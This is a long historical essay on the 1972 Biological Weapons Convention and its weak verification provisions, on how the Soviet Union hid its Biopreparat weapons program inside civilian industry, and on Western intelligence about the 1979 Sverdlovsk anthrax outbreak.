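# Biopreparat and covert Soviet weapons programs in the Gorbachev years

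## The 1972 ban on biological weapons and its lack of inspections

Between 1985 and 1991 the Soviet Union scrapped whole classes of nuclear missiles, let American inspectors watch their destruction, and began pulling troops out of Eastern Europe. Throughout those years it was also violating the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) on a very large scale. It ran an offensive program, one intended to produce usable weapons rather than vaccines or protective gear. The arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg (2014) counts 40 to 50 facilities in that program in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Much of the program was inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization founded in the early 1970s. Western governments grasped its size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. Russia admitted the violation in 1992. In *Biological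 Weapons Arms Control*, Leitenberg (1996) knew of no other case in which a superpower had confessed to breaking a postwar arms control treaty outright.

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader of the Soviet Communist Party in March 1985, wanted relief from an arms race that the Soviet economy could not sustain. He promised openness (*glasnost*) at home and offered arms cuts abroad. In December 1987 he and President Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which both countries destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union destroyed about twice as many as the United States. Inspectors from each side watched the destruction, and some were stationed for years outside a missile plant in the other country. On December 7, 1988, Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that the Soviet armed forces would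 shrink by 500,000 men within two years and that six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. He did not ask for matching cuts. A treaty on conventional forces in Europe followed in 1990, and one on long-range nuclear weapons in 1991.

Until the late 1980s, verification, the collection and judging of evidence on whether a state is keeping an agreement, mostly meant observing from a distance. The nuclear arms treaties of the 1970s relied on "national technical means", the satellites, radars and listening posts that a state can operate without the other side's help. Leitenberg writes that Moscow would not consider on-site inspection, in which foreign or international experts visit a facility to see what it does, before a 1986 agreement in Stockholm on military exercises and the INF Treaty a year later. The BWC dates from the earlier period and has no inspectors,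 for reasons that go back to what the treaty had to ban.

### What the treaty forbids

*President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) defines biological weapons as living microorganisms that cause fatal or incapacitating diseases in humans, animals or plants. The BWC also covers toxins, the poisons that living things make, whether they are taken from an organism or synthesized chemically. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Biological Weapons Convention* page notes that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of such weapons. States could still lawfully develop and store them.

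The BWC closed that gap. In Article I, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins whose kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes." The same ban covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes. Other articles require the parties to destroy any banned items they hold or convert them to peaceful use within nine months, and forbid helping anyone else acquire them.

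The treaty does not list forbidden microbes or set a permitted number of grams. The jurist Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, a legal note for the United Nations, calls this approach a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion. He observes that the treaty names a few "peaceful purposes" but does not really define the term. The treaty permits vaccines, treatments, protective equipment and research on defense against the weapons it outlaws.

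A list of banned microbes would have been simpler to police, but it would have stopped medical work, because a vaccine maker may need the same microbe as a weapons maker. Anything missing from the list, including whatever biologists discovered later, would have been legal. Equipment, knowledge or facilities that serve both civilian and military purposes are called dual-use, and British officials faced this problem as soon as they began to plan a treaty in 1968. According to *The Meaning of 'Emergency Assistance'* (Zanders, 2018), they started from the premise that strict verification was impossible, and they wanted controls that would not hamper legitimate research and business.

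The purpose test is therefore right as law, but it makes evidence of a violation very hard to find. Compliance with the INF Treaty could be checked by counting missiles, whereas the same room with the same biological equipment can be legal or illegal depending on what its owners intend to do with the product. Gary Samore, who worked on the problem in the Clinton and Obama White Houses, writes in *Bioweapons research is banned by an international treaty but nobody is checking* (2021) that developing protection usually means handling dangerous pathogens, so telling a defensive program from an offensive one often comes down to intent, "and intent is hard to verify."

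Honest governments also have trouble separating defensive research from offensive research. President Richard Nixon confined American work to defense in 1969, but his directive, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (published by the U.S. Department of State), still allowed research into whatever "offensive aspects" the designers of defenses needed to understand. That exception was reasonable, but a cheating state would use the same one as an excuse.

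Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky (1991), in *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament*, stressed that reliable biological weapons take a major industrial effort. They cited an American plant in Arkansas that, together with the works beside it, needed an initial workforce of 858. Samore stresses instead that a few people in a small building can produce a dangerous quantity. The first claim is about a tested military arsenal, and the second is about a stock of agent. The Soviet program was of the large kind, but its size did not reveal it to outside observers, because a big plant for biological weapons can pass for a big plant for medicines.

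Meselson and colleagues, one of whom worked at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, proposed checking for secrecy rather than trying to judge intent. They argued that forbidden work cannot go on in a laboratory where visitors may enter any room and talk to any member of staff, so openness is evidence of compliance and is easier to check than purpose. The argument is sound for declared laboratories, but it does not help with sites that a government has never declared or will not open.

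### Washington gives up its weapons, London drafts a treaty

Diplomats had long handled chemical and biological weapons together, but in August 1968 Britain gave the disarmament committee in Geneva a working paper on a treaty for biological weapons alone. The paper proposed that a body of experts under the United Nations investigate any well-founded allegation that a party had broken the treaty, by using the weapons or otherwise. American officials disliked the idea and would accept nothing beyond a paper for discussion. Zanders reports that they were so opposed to a treaty without proper verification that they warned London they would feel obliged to attack one in public.

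The British government went ahead, and on July 10, 1969 the minister Fred Mulley tabled a full draft. He told Parliament the same day, in an answer printed in Hansard's *Chemical and Biological Warfare*, that the draft would ban the production and possession of biological weapons as well as their use. It would also ban research aimed at producing them.

The United States changed its position four months later, after the first presidential-level review of its chemical and biological warfare policy. Nixon, who had ordered the review, announced the result on November 25, 1969. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) said that biological weapons have "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences." The United States would renounce them, limit itself to defensive research and support the principles of the British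 draft. He extended the decision to toxins in February 1970. Over the next three years, the United States destroyed its entire stockpile, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*.

Meselson and colleagues remark that this was an odd way to do arms control, because a major possessor gave up a whole class of weapon before there was a treaty. Having already disarmed, the United States had nothing left to trade for inspections. It also thought it had little to lose from a weak treaty, because any other state that signed would be accepting a restriction that already bound Americans.

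The talks stalled for more than a year because the Soviet Union and its allies insisted on one treaty for chemical and biological weapons. They warned that a separate biological treaty might speed up the chemical arms race. On March 30, 1971, they reversed their position and submitted a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins. The United States agreed to work from it, and on August 5 the Soviet and American governments submitted identical texts. The General Assembly endorsed the result that December by 110 votes to none, according to the negotiating history in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. France abstained, partly because it thought the international controls inadequate. China, which had taken no part in the talks, later called the treaty a "sham". Governments began signing on April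 10, 1972, and the treaty entered into force on March 26, 1975.

### What the negotiators dropped in 1971

Later writers often say that the British draft provided for inspections and that Moscow had them removed. In Samore's account, the draft would have required states to identify facilities with weapons potential and accept visits from an international agency, but the Soviet Union made removing these provisions a condition of joining. Leitenberg likewise told a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives that the American and Soviet negotiators deleted on-site verification along with the ban on research.

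The documents of the time support him on research but suggest the opposite on inspections. In the spring of 1971, Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told the president in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that neither the British nor the Soviet draft provided for on-site verification, and that both relied on complaints and investigations under the United Nations. The articles of the British draft that Zanders reproduces support Kissinger's description of it, since they provide for no declarations of facilities and no routine visits.

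The British drafts set out two procedures for investigation. A state that believed it had been attacked with biological weapons could go straight to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate at once without needing anyone's permission. A state with any other complaint, such as that a neighbor was secretly producing weapons, had to ask the Security Council to order an investigation. Mulley explained that a victim would gladly let investigators into its territory, but an accused state "might well object", so investigations of these other complaints could not be automatic.

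The final text dropped the automatic track, the ban on research and the explicit ban on use. Asked in November 1971 whether the government would try to restore the provisions on use, the Foreign Office minister Joseph Godber replied that the text was "the best available compromise in the circumstances" and that reopening it could put the whole treaty at risk (Hansard, 1971). A ban on research would in any case have been hard to reconcile with American policy, because Nixon's directive still allowed considerable study of offensive methods in the name of defense.

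The British draft probably would not have exposed the Soviet program. Biopreparat violated the ban by secretly developing and producing weapons, and under the draft, complaints about those activities would have gone to the Security Council, as they do under the BWC. In 1987 the General Assembly gave the Secretary-General authority, outside the treaty, to investigate alleged use. This restored most of what Britain had wanted for allegations of use, but it did not help uncover hidden laboratories. The 1968 paper's broader proposal for experts who could investigate any breach might have mattered more, though they too would have needed the accused state to let them in.

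In 1968 Washington had threatened to denounce a treaty without verification, but three years later it accepted one. Kissinger gave Nixon two reasons for doing so. On-site verification could work only if it was extraordinarily intrusive, for the United States as much as for the Soviet Union, and biological weapons were of questionable military use, so a cheat would gain little. All the agencies involved therefore judged the complaint procedures "the only attainable system and hence adequate for these particular weapons." Meselson and colleagues add that the Americans expected long delays if they pressed for more, and that the Soviet Union then generally preferred national means of verification to international ones. Sweden and others did press for more, without success.

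Kissinger's first reason has held up well, and American agencies were still arguing something close to it in the 1990s. His second reason was a guess about how other governments valued these weapons. It was wrong about the Soviet Union, whose leaders approved a huge expansion of their program at about the time the General Assembly was voting. The word "hence" in the agencies' judgment is not justified, because the lack of a better system is a reason to sign a treaty but not evidence that the other side will keep it.

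### Complaints in place of inspections

The convention relied on two short articles in place of a verification system. Under Article V, the parties agree to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problems that arise, directly or through "appropriate international procedures" within the United Nations. The article sets no deadline and does not require any party to open a facility to inspection. A government that suspected a violation could raise the question, but the other government could answer as it liked.

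Article VI covers suspicions that talks have not settled. A party that finds another in breach may lodge a complaint with the Security Council, which may start an investigation, and every party undertakes to cooperate with any investigation. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto the decision to start one. These members included the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain, the three governments that kept the treaty's official copies, so each of them could block an inquiry into its own conduct or an ally's.

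Some governments saw at once that a veto could block an investigation, and they tried to make that less likely. Two weeks after the signing, the ambassadors of Poland, Britain and Yugoslavia asked the Security Council to consider a draft resolution (Kulaga, Crowe and Mojsov, 1972, *Letter dated 25 April 1972 from the Permanent Representatives*). In it, the Council would have declared itself ready to consider any complaint immediately and to take "all necessary measures" to investigate it. The Council never adopted the resolution, which would have put some political pressure on members not to use their veto but would have left the veto intact.

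Under Article VI, a complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity", a hurdle that draws less comment than the veto. Without a right to visit suspect sites, a government had to gather that evidence from satellites, intercepted signals or people who had left the country, and then decide how much of it to show the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a seat. Satellites could photograph the roof of a suspect institute, but Western governments depended on somebody from inside to learn what work was done there and why.

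## How the Soviet Union hid a weapons program inside civilian industry, 1971 to 1985

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but Igor Domaradskij, a microbiologist who later joined Biopreparat, recalled that by the late 1960s the work had yielded so little that the military command considered ending it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives two likely reasons. Most senior officers thought that nuclear weapons had made biological ones superfluous. Soviet biology was also very weak, because Stalin and then Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and the state had barred biologists from teaching it until 1964. By the late 1960s, Western laboratories were close to genetic engineering, the direct alteration of an organism's genes, but most Soviet microbiologists did not understand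 the science behind it.

The leadership rebuilt the program on a far larger scale instead of closing it. Russia still keeps the order secret, so historians have to infer its date. Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval to the very end of 1971. Zilinskas places the decision only between 1969 and 1971, and says a top secret 1971 edict put it into effect. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, also describes a secret decree in 1971, then a supervising council under the Academy of Sciences in 1972 and a 1973 decree that founded Biopreparat. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear Blindness*, dates the founding to 1973 and 1974.

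These differences are small, and the order of events is fairly clear. Soviet leaders decided to expand the program, signed the BWC in April 1972, and then set up an organization to hide the work. This sequence rules out the most charitable explanation, that an old, legal program continued after the treaty only because nobody stopped it.

### Why expand a program just as the treaty banned it?

Zilinskas credits Yuri Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov with the decision. Ovchinnikov, a gifted chemist and ambitious Communist, became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in his mid-thirties and wanted money for modern biology. By the early 1970s he was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. He also advised the Military-Industrial Commission, which, according to slides from the University of Maryland (2013), oversaw every Soviet weapon from the building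 of the factory to the finished product. Smirnov, who had run the General Staff's biological warfare directorate since 1954, needed a reason for his program to survive.

Pasechnik, who later defected, said that Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, urging it to apply the new biotechnology to weapons. Pasechnik never read the memorandum, but friends in the Academy described it to him. Ovchinnikov reportedly modeled it on a physicist's letter to Stalin about nuclear weapons. In another story, Ovchinnikov remarked that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas, who wrote a long history of the program with Leitenberg in 2012, does not know whether the quotation is real. Several former weapons scientists told the two men that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and wanted influence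 and funds to distribute.

Carus (2014), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of that history, accepts that biologists used the military's interest to revive a ruined field. Wellerstein (2012), in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, reports hearing Leitenberg say much the same in a talk. A second edict, in 1974, also fits this account, since it promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, as a scientist with Ovchinnikov's aims would have wanted.

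This explanation has the most testimony behind it, but nearly all the witnesses were scientists and their managers. They could see Ovchinnikov at work but could not observe the General Staff, where, according to Zilinskas, the decision was made. The scientists' search for money explains who proposed the program, but not why the generals agreed to pay for it.

The military rationale is harder to reconstruct. In the early 1970s the General Staff believed that the United States was well ahead in strategic forces and would survive a nuclear war in better shape. A biological weapon used against the survivors might have offset that advantage. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) presents this as the Soviet plan for all-out war. Zilinskas is more cautious, because the scientists he interviewed had no access to war plans and were repeating what military colleagues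 had let slip. Many of the scientists named China as the target. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the border in 1969, and the General Staff was holding three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West.

The weapons fit the supposed plan poorly. Leitenberg found only aircraft sprays and bombs, neither of which could reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. He concludes that Europe and China must have been the targets, but he infers this by elimination. In the earlier talk, according to Wellerstein's notes, he had said that the Soviets were apparently not thinking of China either. In the early 1990s an American team interviewed former Soviet planners at length about strategy, and the word "biological" never appears in the two volumes of results. Zilinskas attributes this to secrecy, and he may be right. But if most war planners had never heard of the weapon, it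 was not part of most war plans. Secrecy also meant that the weapon could not deter anyone, so its only value was surprise.

Perhaps nobody had to make a convincing military case for the program. Former Soviet officers and analysts said Leonid Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions and left them to the Defense Ministry, with hardly any political check on what it bought. The ministry habitually matched any new American technology. Brezhnev is also quoted as telling the Politburo in 1971 that the Soviet Union would go along with the capitalists to get their credits and technology while continuing "massive military programs." If the quotation is genuine, he would have seen little contradiction in signing a treaty and expanding the program it banned. Wellerstein considers runaway bureaucracy as an explanation but is not fully convinced. It seems more plausible than he allows, given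 how little the Politburo asked of its generals.

Soviet officials also believed that the Americans were cheating. In August 1967 a secret Soviet decree reviewed the evidence of an American chemical and biological weapons program and called for Soviet preparations to match it. The former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff could find only an index entry for the decree, since the files remain closed. The United States did have such a program at the time, but Soviet suspicion outlasted Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons two years later. When the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, as they were being turned over to cancer research, he complained that the visit was superficial. An American army journal had published an article in 1970 speculating about future biological weapons. Soviet officials probably read it as a statement of policy,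 because such an article would have needed official approval in Moscow.

It is uncertain whether Soviet leaders believed that the United States still had a secret biological weapons program. Every former weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended KGB briefings on the supposed American program. But the briefings were a security measure meant to keep staff willing and quiet, so they are poor evidence of what the leaders thought. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services saw enough raw information to know that the United States had stopped. They had little reason to argue this with generals who wanted more money.

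### The false messages from Washington

The United States itself supplied some of the evidence that it was still pursuing biological weapons. From 1965 the Army and the FBI ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. For about a year and a half after Nixon renounced biological weapons, they used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing an offensive program. Leitenberg calls this "incomprehensibly foolish" and says that other parts of the government knew nothing about it. The National Security Council and the CIA found out early in 1971, and the messages had ended by the middle of that year.

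Stopping the messages did not undo their effect. As Wellerstein points out, Washington could hardly tell Moscow that part of the Soviets' intelligence was invented, and nobody there would have believed such a claim.

Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether the Americans had been too clever in their deception. They sent messages through several channels, including Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who was secretly working for them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the 2012 book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have given the program some impetus by reinforcing an existing Soviet belief. In 2014, however, Leitenberg told Congress that the messages had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the BWC.

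He had three reasons for this. Former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior figures in the program had given him that impression in interviews. He had found no mention of the American messages in the Central Committee papers he had seen. Soviet intelligence also never identified where in the United States the supposed work was taking place.

The papers are weaker evidence than they look, because they date from 1986 to 1992, when an official had no need to cite a spy's report from 1970. The interviews are stronger evidence, but Brezhnev, Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had all died by the end of 1989, before any Western historian could question them. The timing fits the other view, since the messages reached Moscow during the months when the General Staff was deciding.

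Still, the deception cannot have been the origin of the program, which was four decades old, or of Ovchinnikov's proposal, which rested on what genetic engineering could do. If it had any effect, it was on the argument inside the General Staff, where Smirnov had to win over officers who thought biological weapons useless and could now point out that the Americans had dropped them for that reason. A report that the Americans had only pretended to drop them would have helped him greatly. No available document shows that he used one, so the evidence supports little more than "may have encouraged."

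### A civilian owner and a military customer

Whether work is legal under the BWC depends on its purpose, so the Soviet Union hid its weapons program by giving every building a lawful purpose. On paper, Biopreparat was an industrial association under the ministry for the medical and microbiological industries. The Soviet Union already had a large civilian industry that used microbes to make medicines, dietary supplements and protein, so another group of such plants did not look strange.

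Biopreparat did its weapons work for the Defense Ministry. In the early 1970s the ministry's General Staff replaced Smirnov's old office with a new 15th Directorate, which he ran until 1985. By Smithson's account, the directorate funded Biopreparat, supplied most of its staff and supervised its work. Biopreparat's director, Yuri Kalinin, was a general. Both the directorate and Biopreparat used post office box numbers as cover names. The ministry also kept its own older weapons institutes running alongside the new ones, on a separate budget. In Davis's view, Biopreparat existed mainly to hide such military work behind a civilian front.

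Other ministries had smaller parts. The Ministry of Agriculture worked on weapons against crops and livestock. The Ministry of Health and five institutes of the Academy of Sciences also took on tasks, and the Ministry of Trade quietly bought equipment. Each ministry involved had a special office to keep the weapons work separate from its other work. The Ministry of Justice had dedicated judges and lawyers for legal matters involving the program's sites or staff.

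Many Biopreparat plants made real veterinary and pharmaceutical products for export and the home market. This was a much better disguise than an empty factory with a false sign, because the plants had goods to show anyone who asked. Davis says civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any Biopreparat site. He gives no source for the figure, which would be hard to measure where one building was used for both civilian and weapons work. He adds that some sites were only workshops, garages or cover operations.

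### What the staff knew

*The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas 2006) describes several layers of cover stories, which Soviet officials called "legends." If outsiders learned that a Biopreparat institute was studying a dangerous virus, the legend was that it was developing a vaccine. That could not explain the guards and the silence, so a local official who noticed them and became curious was told that the institute's work was defensive and therefore secret. The Soviet Union did have a real program of defense against biological attack, code-named Problem 5, which relied on a network of public health institutes originally set up to control plague.

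The cover story was good because it was partly true and the work it described was entirely legal under the BWC. It also fooled most of the scientists on Problem 5, who knew nothing of Ferment, the offensive program against people. The Biopreparat scientists on Ferment knew about Problem 5 because it was their cover. The work against animals and plants had a separate code name, Ekology. Even in Politburo papers, officials wrote of "special problems" instead of naming the weapons.

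Inside the institutes, Smithson describes four levels of knowledge:

| Level | What the scientist learned |
|---|---|
| First | The job was research, for example on how a microbe causes disease |
| Second | The research served defense against an aggressive American program |
| Third | The work was offensive, with an overview of some of the weapons projects |
| Fourth | Details of particular weapons projects and some of the links between them |

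The program recruited scientists from the best universities, and most thought they were taking ordinary research posts. They learned about the program in stages and signed a promise of secrecy at each one. One scientist vomited within minutes of learning, at the second stage, that it was a weapons program.

Zilinskas writes that most of the scientists, engineers and technicians did not know enough about the whole program to know what their work was for. That is probably right about what they had been told, but many must have guessed more. Smithson's interviewees had noticed the unusual security at nearby buildings and the odd rule against talking to the laboratory next door. They suspected weapons long before anyone confirmed it, but kept their suspicions to themselves.

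Very few people knew the full extent of the program. Biopreparat's top managers could learn what was going on in all its institutes, but they were not cleared to know how the leadership had reached its decisions or how the military meant to use the weapons. Only a small group in the General Staff and the party leadership knew this. The program was more highly classified than nuclear weapons because, according to Zilinskas, nuclear weapons were legal, unlike biological ones.

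The KGB guarded the sites and spied on their staff. Some of the scientists lived in remote closed cities that did not appear on maps. Smithson says this of the scientists in general, but Pasechnik's institute was in Leningrad and two others were in the Moscow region. Good pay, special shops and holidays made the work attractive, and fear made it hard to leave. A scientist with a bad conscience had no free newspaper, independent court or real parliament to turn to. Only a handful of the most trusted could travel abroad, and they also knew the most, so the system depended heavily on their loyalty.

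### Factories that waited for an order

A large stock of biological weapons has no peaceful explanation, so it is among the most incriminating things a party to the BWC can own. Soviet planners reduced their need for one by building mobilization capacity, meaning plants that could start making weapons on order. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight of them. Together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of agent within a year if the leadership had expected a major war and ordered production. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists six standby sites, five in Russia and one at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

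Keeping plants on standby made the concealment much stronger. The BWC's ban does not mention factories. A standby plant could make lawful products for years, and an inspector who found no forbidden agent would have had to argue from its size, layout or lack of commercial sense that it was meant for weapons. Wellerstein doubted that verification was as hopeless as people say, because tons of agent are hard to hide. That is a reasonable point about stockpiles, but it does not apply to a plant that has not yet been ordered to make any agent.

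The Soviet Union must have held some stocks throughout this period, because Politburo papers from late 1986 onward discuss destroying existing stocks while keeping the rest of the program. The proposal also suggests that the leadership thought it could do without the stocks but not the rest of the program.

### How large the program was, and how anyone knows

The published counts of sites and staff look like this:

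| Source | Sites | Biopreparat staff | Whole program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leitenberg | 40 to 50 in all | No figure | No figure |
| Smithson | 40 to 50 in all, just under 40 of them in Biopreparat | About 30,000 on weapons work | About 65,000 |
| Issues in Science and Technology | 47 non-military, plus 5 military | About 40,000, including 9,000 scientists and engineers | About 70,000 |
| Davis | 52 in Biopreparat alone | At least 50,000 | About 65,000, with 15,000 in the Defense Ministry |

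The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Smithson's 30,000 covers only the Biopreparat employees who worked on weapons, while the 40,000 covers everyone it employed, so they could both be right. Davis's 52 sites include the garages. The figure of 9,000 scientists and engineers is the most useful for judging the program's scientific capacity, since most of the workforce were technicians and other support staff.

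The matching totals of 65,000 to 70,000 staff are best read as repetitions of a single estimate by Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, so their agreement adds little support. *Bioweapons from Russia* takes its staff figures from him. Smithson has visited 16 of the sites and interviewed more than a hundred of the program's scientists, but she also cites Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), and works that draw on him for her headcounts. None of the four sources cites a Soviet payroll or staffing document. The site counts are more reliable because Western officials and scientists later gained access to many of the Biopreparat institutes.

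Alibek was well placed to know a great deal because he had run one of the largest production plants before his promotion, but he was not always right. Leitenberg said in a 2012 talk that "some of Alibek is right, some is not," and that his claims need careful sifting. The main example was Alibek's claim that the Soviet Union had put biological warheads on its SS-18 intercontinental missiles. Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that engineers had worked on the idea and abandoned it, whereas Davis had stated as fact in 1999 that such warheads were ready before 1985. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's later history is more convincing on this point because they compared many accounts and looked specifically for evidence of a finished weapon.

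Memoirs and interviews are also the main source for the levels of clearance, the legends and Ovchinnikov's role. These accounts are more reliable than the missile story because people who worked at different institutes describe much the same system from their own experience. Domaradskij's memoir is a useful check on Alibek's because Domaradskij stayed in Russia and had no reason to try to impress a Western government.

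Documents cover only part of the program's history. The most important are the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes translations of some of them. The papers prove that senior officials knew of the program and discussed how to conceal it. But they date from the last years of the Soviet Union and cannot settle why it expanded the program in 1971. Hoffman also found that officials misled one another in the papers, as well as misleading foreigners.

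The least is known about the Defense Ministry's part in the program. Its archives are closed, and Russian law forbids anyone to reveal details of the old program. Zilinskas wrote that by 2006 nobody from the ministry had spoken truthfully about its role. He called the military side larger and more important than the civilian one, but Alibek put it at about 15,000 people, compared with 40,000 at Biopreparat.

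## What the West suspected before 1989, and how good the evidence was

Western governments got their best early evidence of the Soviet program from an accident. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped into the air from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in Sverdlovsk, a city about 1,400 kilometers east of Moscow. At least 66 people in the city died. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock, and people usually catch it through the skin from sick animals or their hides, and more rarely by eating infected meat or breathing in spores. Within a year, American intelligence agencies had correctly blamed the military site, but many Western scientists did not believe them, and the dispute continued after the Soviet Union collapsed.

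### The outbreak and the first reports

The first patients reached hospital on April 4, and laboratory tests identified anthrax about a week later. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructs the city's response. One hospital took most of the suspected cases. Officials buried the dead in coffins with chlorinated lime, in a designated part of a city cemetery. Fire crews washed buildings and trees, police shot stray dogs, and clinics vaccinated about 80 percent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. Posters and newspapers warned against uninspected meat, and guards at highway checkpoints seized and burned it. The KGB confiscated the hospital records.

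News of the outbreak took six months to reach Washington. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects 32 documents, most of them declassified, that show how it arrived. In October 1979 the CIA had a Soviet émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths that May at a biological warfare institute. Its analysts considered a weapons accident one possible explanation but concluded that they had too little evidence to allege illegal storage. Early in 1980 a Russian-language magazine in Frankfurt, and then the West German tabloid *Bild Zeitung*, reported an explosion at a secret military plant and about a thousand deaths. American analysts went back to satellite photographs and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defense minister.

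In mid-March 1980 the US Embassy in Moscow formally asked the Foreign Ministry what had happened in Sverdlovsk. The ministry replied within days that anthrax had broken out naturally among farm animals and that people had eaten meat sold in breach of veterinary rules. By then, White House officials had leaked the affair to the press. On March 24 the Soviet news agency Tass called the accusation "A Germ of Lying". The State Department asked for confidential talks between American and Soviet medical specialists, but Moscow would not let foreign investigators into the city.

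The leak seems unlikely to have ruined a chance to settle the matter quietly, though some people thought it had. The authorities in Sverdlovsk had been publicly blaming meat since April 1979, and a truthful answer would have meant admitting to a breach of the BWC. The meat story was also hard to disprove from abroad because, like the cover stories at Biopreparat's institutes, it was partly true. Anthrax was common in the region, animals south of the city had died of it, and a Soviet legal journal described the trial of two people for selling the meat.

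### What Washington concluded in 1980

The American agencies put their case together in the same month. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* concluded that the disease was probably pulmonary anthrax, which people catch by breathing in spores. The committee traced it to an accident at the military site and judged that the quantity released was larger than any peaceful purpose would need. It saw a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons program.

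The State Department dissented from that last step. It accepted that the accident involved stocks of a biological weapon, but did not think the evidence showed that the site was currently producing weapons. Boris Yeltsin, the region's Communist Party chief in 1979 and later president of Russia, said that Yuri Andropov, then chairman of the KGB, had ordered the production facilities at Sverdlovsk scrapped after the outbreak, but that the laboratories had moved to another region. Wampler and Blanton name Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, as the site that replaced the lost production. The State Department's caution about Sverdlovsk was therefore reasonable, even though the national program continued.

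Outsiders had reasons for doubt. Most of the intelligence sources were repeating what Soviet doctors had told them. A legal anthrax defense program might also have had an accident. The government kept most of its evidence secret, so outside scientists could not test it.

The CIA showed its evidence to one outside scientist, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons and held a security clearance. In 1980 he found a gap in the American theory that a single cloud of anthrax spores had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk. People had gone on dying for nearly two months, which seemed too long for one cloud. The analysts attributed the later deaths to meat from animals that the cloud had infected, but Meselson saw no sign of intestinal anthrax in their reports, which made him doubt their sources. He also knew of an American physicist, Donald Ellis, who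 had worked in Sverdlovsk from mid-April to mid-May 1979 and noticed nothing unusual.

The anthrax that caused the 1979 Sverdlovsk outbreak was released into the air, even though some victims fell ill weeks later. Researchers in the 1950s had found that inhaled spores can cause illness after such a delay, but both sides of the debate had overlooked this. Ellis's testimony that he had noticed nothing unusual in Sverdlovsk was weak evidence, since most of the victims came from one district of a very large city.

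### Meselson's talks in Moscow

Meselson kept asking Soviet officials for a meeting. He nearly arranged one in 1983, but the plan fell through after the Soviet air force shot down a Korean airliner. In August 1986, with Gorbachev in power, he spent four days in Moscow with four physicians who had gone to Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. His memorandum of the talks, *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986), gives a far more detailed account than the Soviet government had offered before.

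According to the physicians, a wet summer in 1978 left farmers short of fodder, so the authorities let private owners buy a feed supplement made from bones and slaughterhouse waste. A plant at Aramil, near Sverdlovsk, failed to sterilize one batch of 29 tons, which went on sale on March 25, 1979. Animals that ate it caught anthrax, and their owners slaughtered them and sold the meat. Of the 96 people who fell ill, 79 had intestinal anthrax and 17 had skin anthrax. All 64 who died had the intestinal form. About 30 percent of the patients worked at one ceramics factory, where an infected carcass had gone on sale. The physicians said that no military personnel fell ill and that the army never took over the response.

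Back in Washington, Meselson briefed officials from four agencies. He told them that the Soviet story "seemed to hang together" but was not yet satisfactory, and that he wanted to find out whether it was true. The State Department commented that he had not asked the Soviets the tough questions. During another visit to Moscow, in January 1988, he told American diplomats that the explanation was completely plausible but that whether it was completely truthful was another question, according to the U.S. Embassy Moscow's *Discussions on 1979 Sverdlovsk "Anthrax" Incident and Current Status of Chemical Weapons* (1988).

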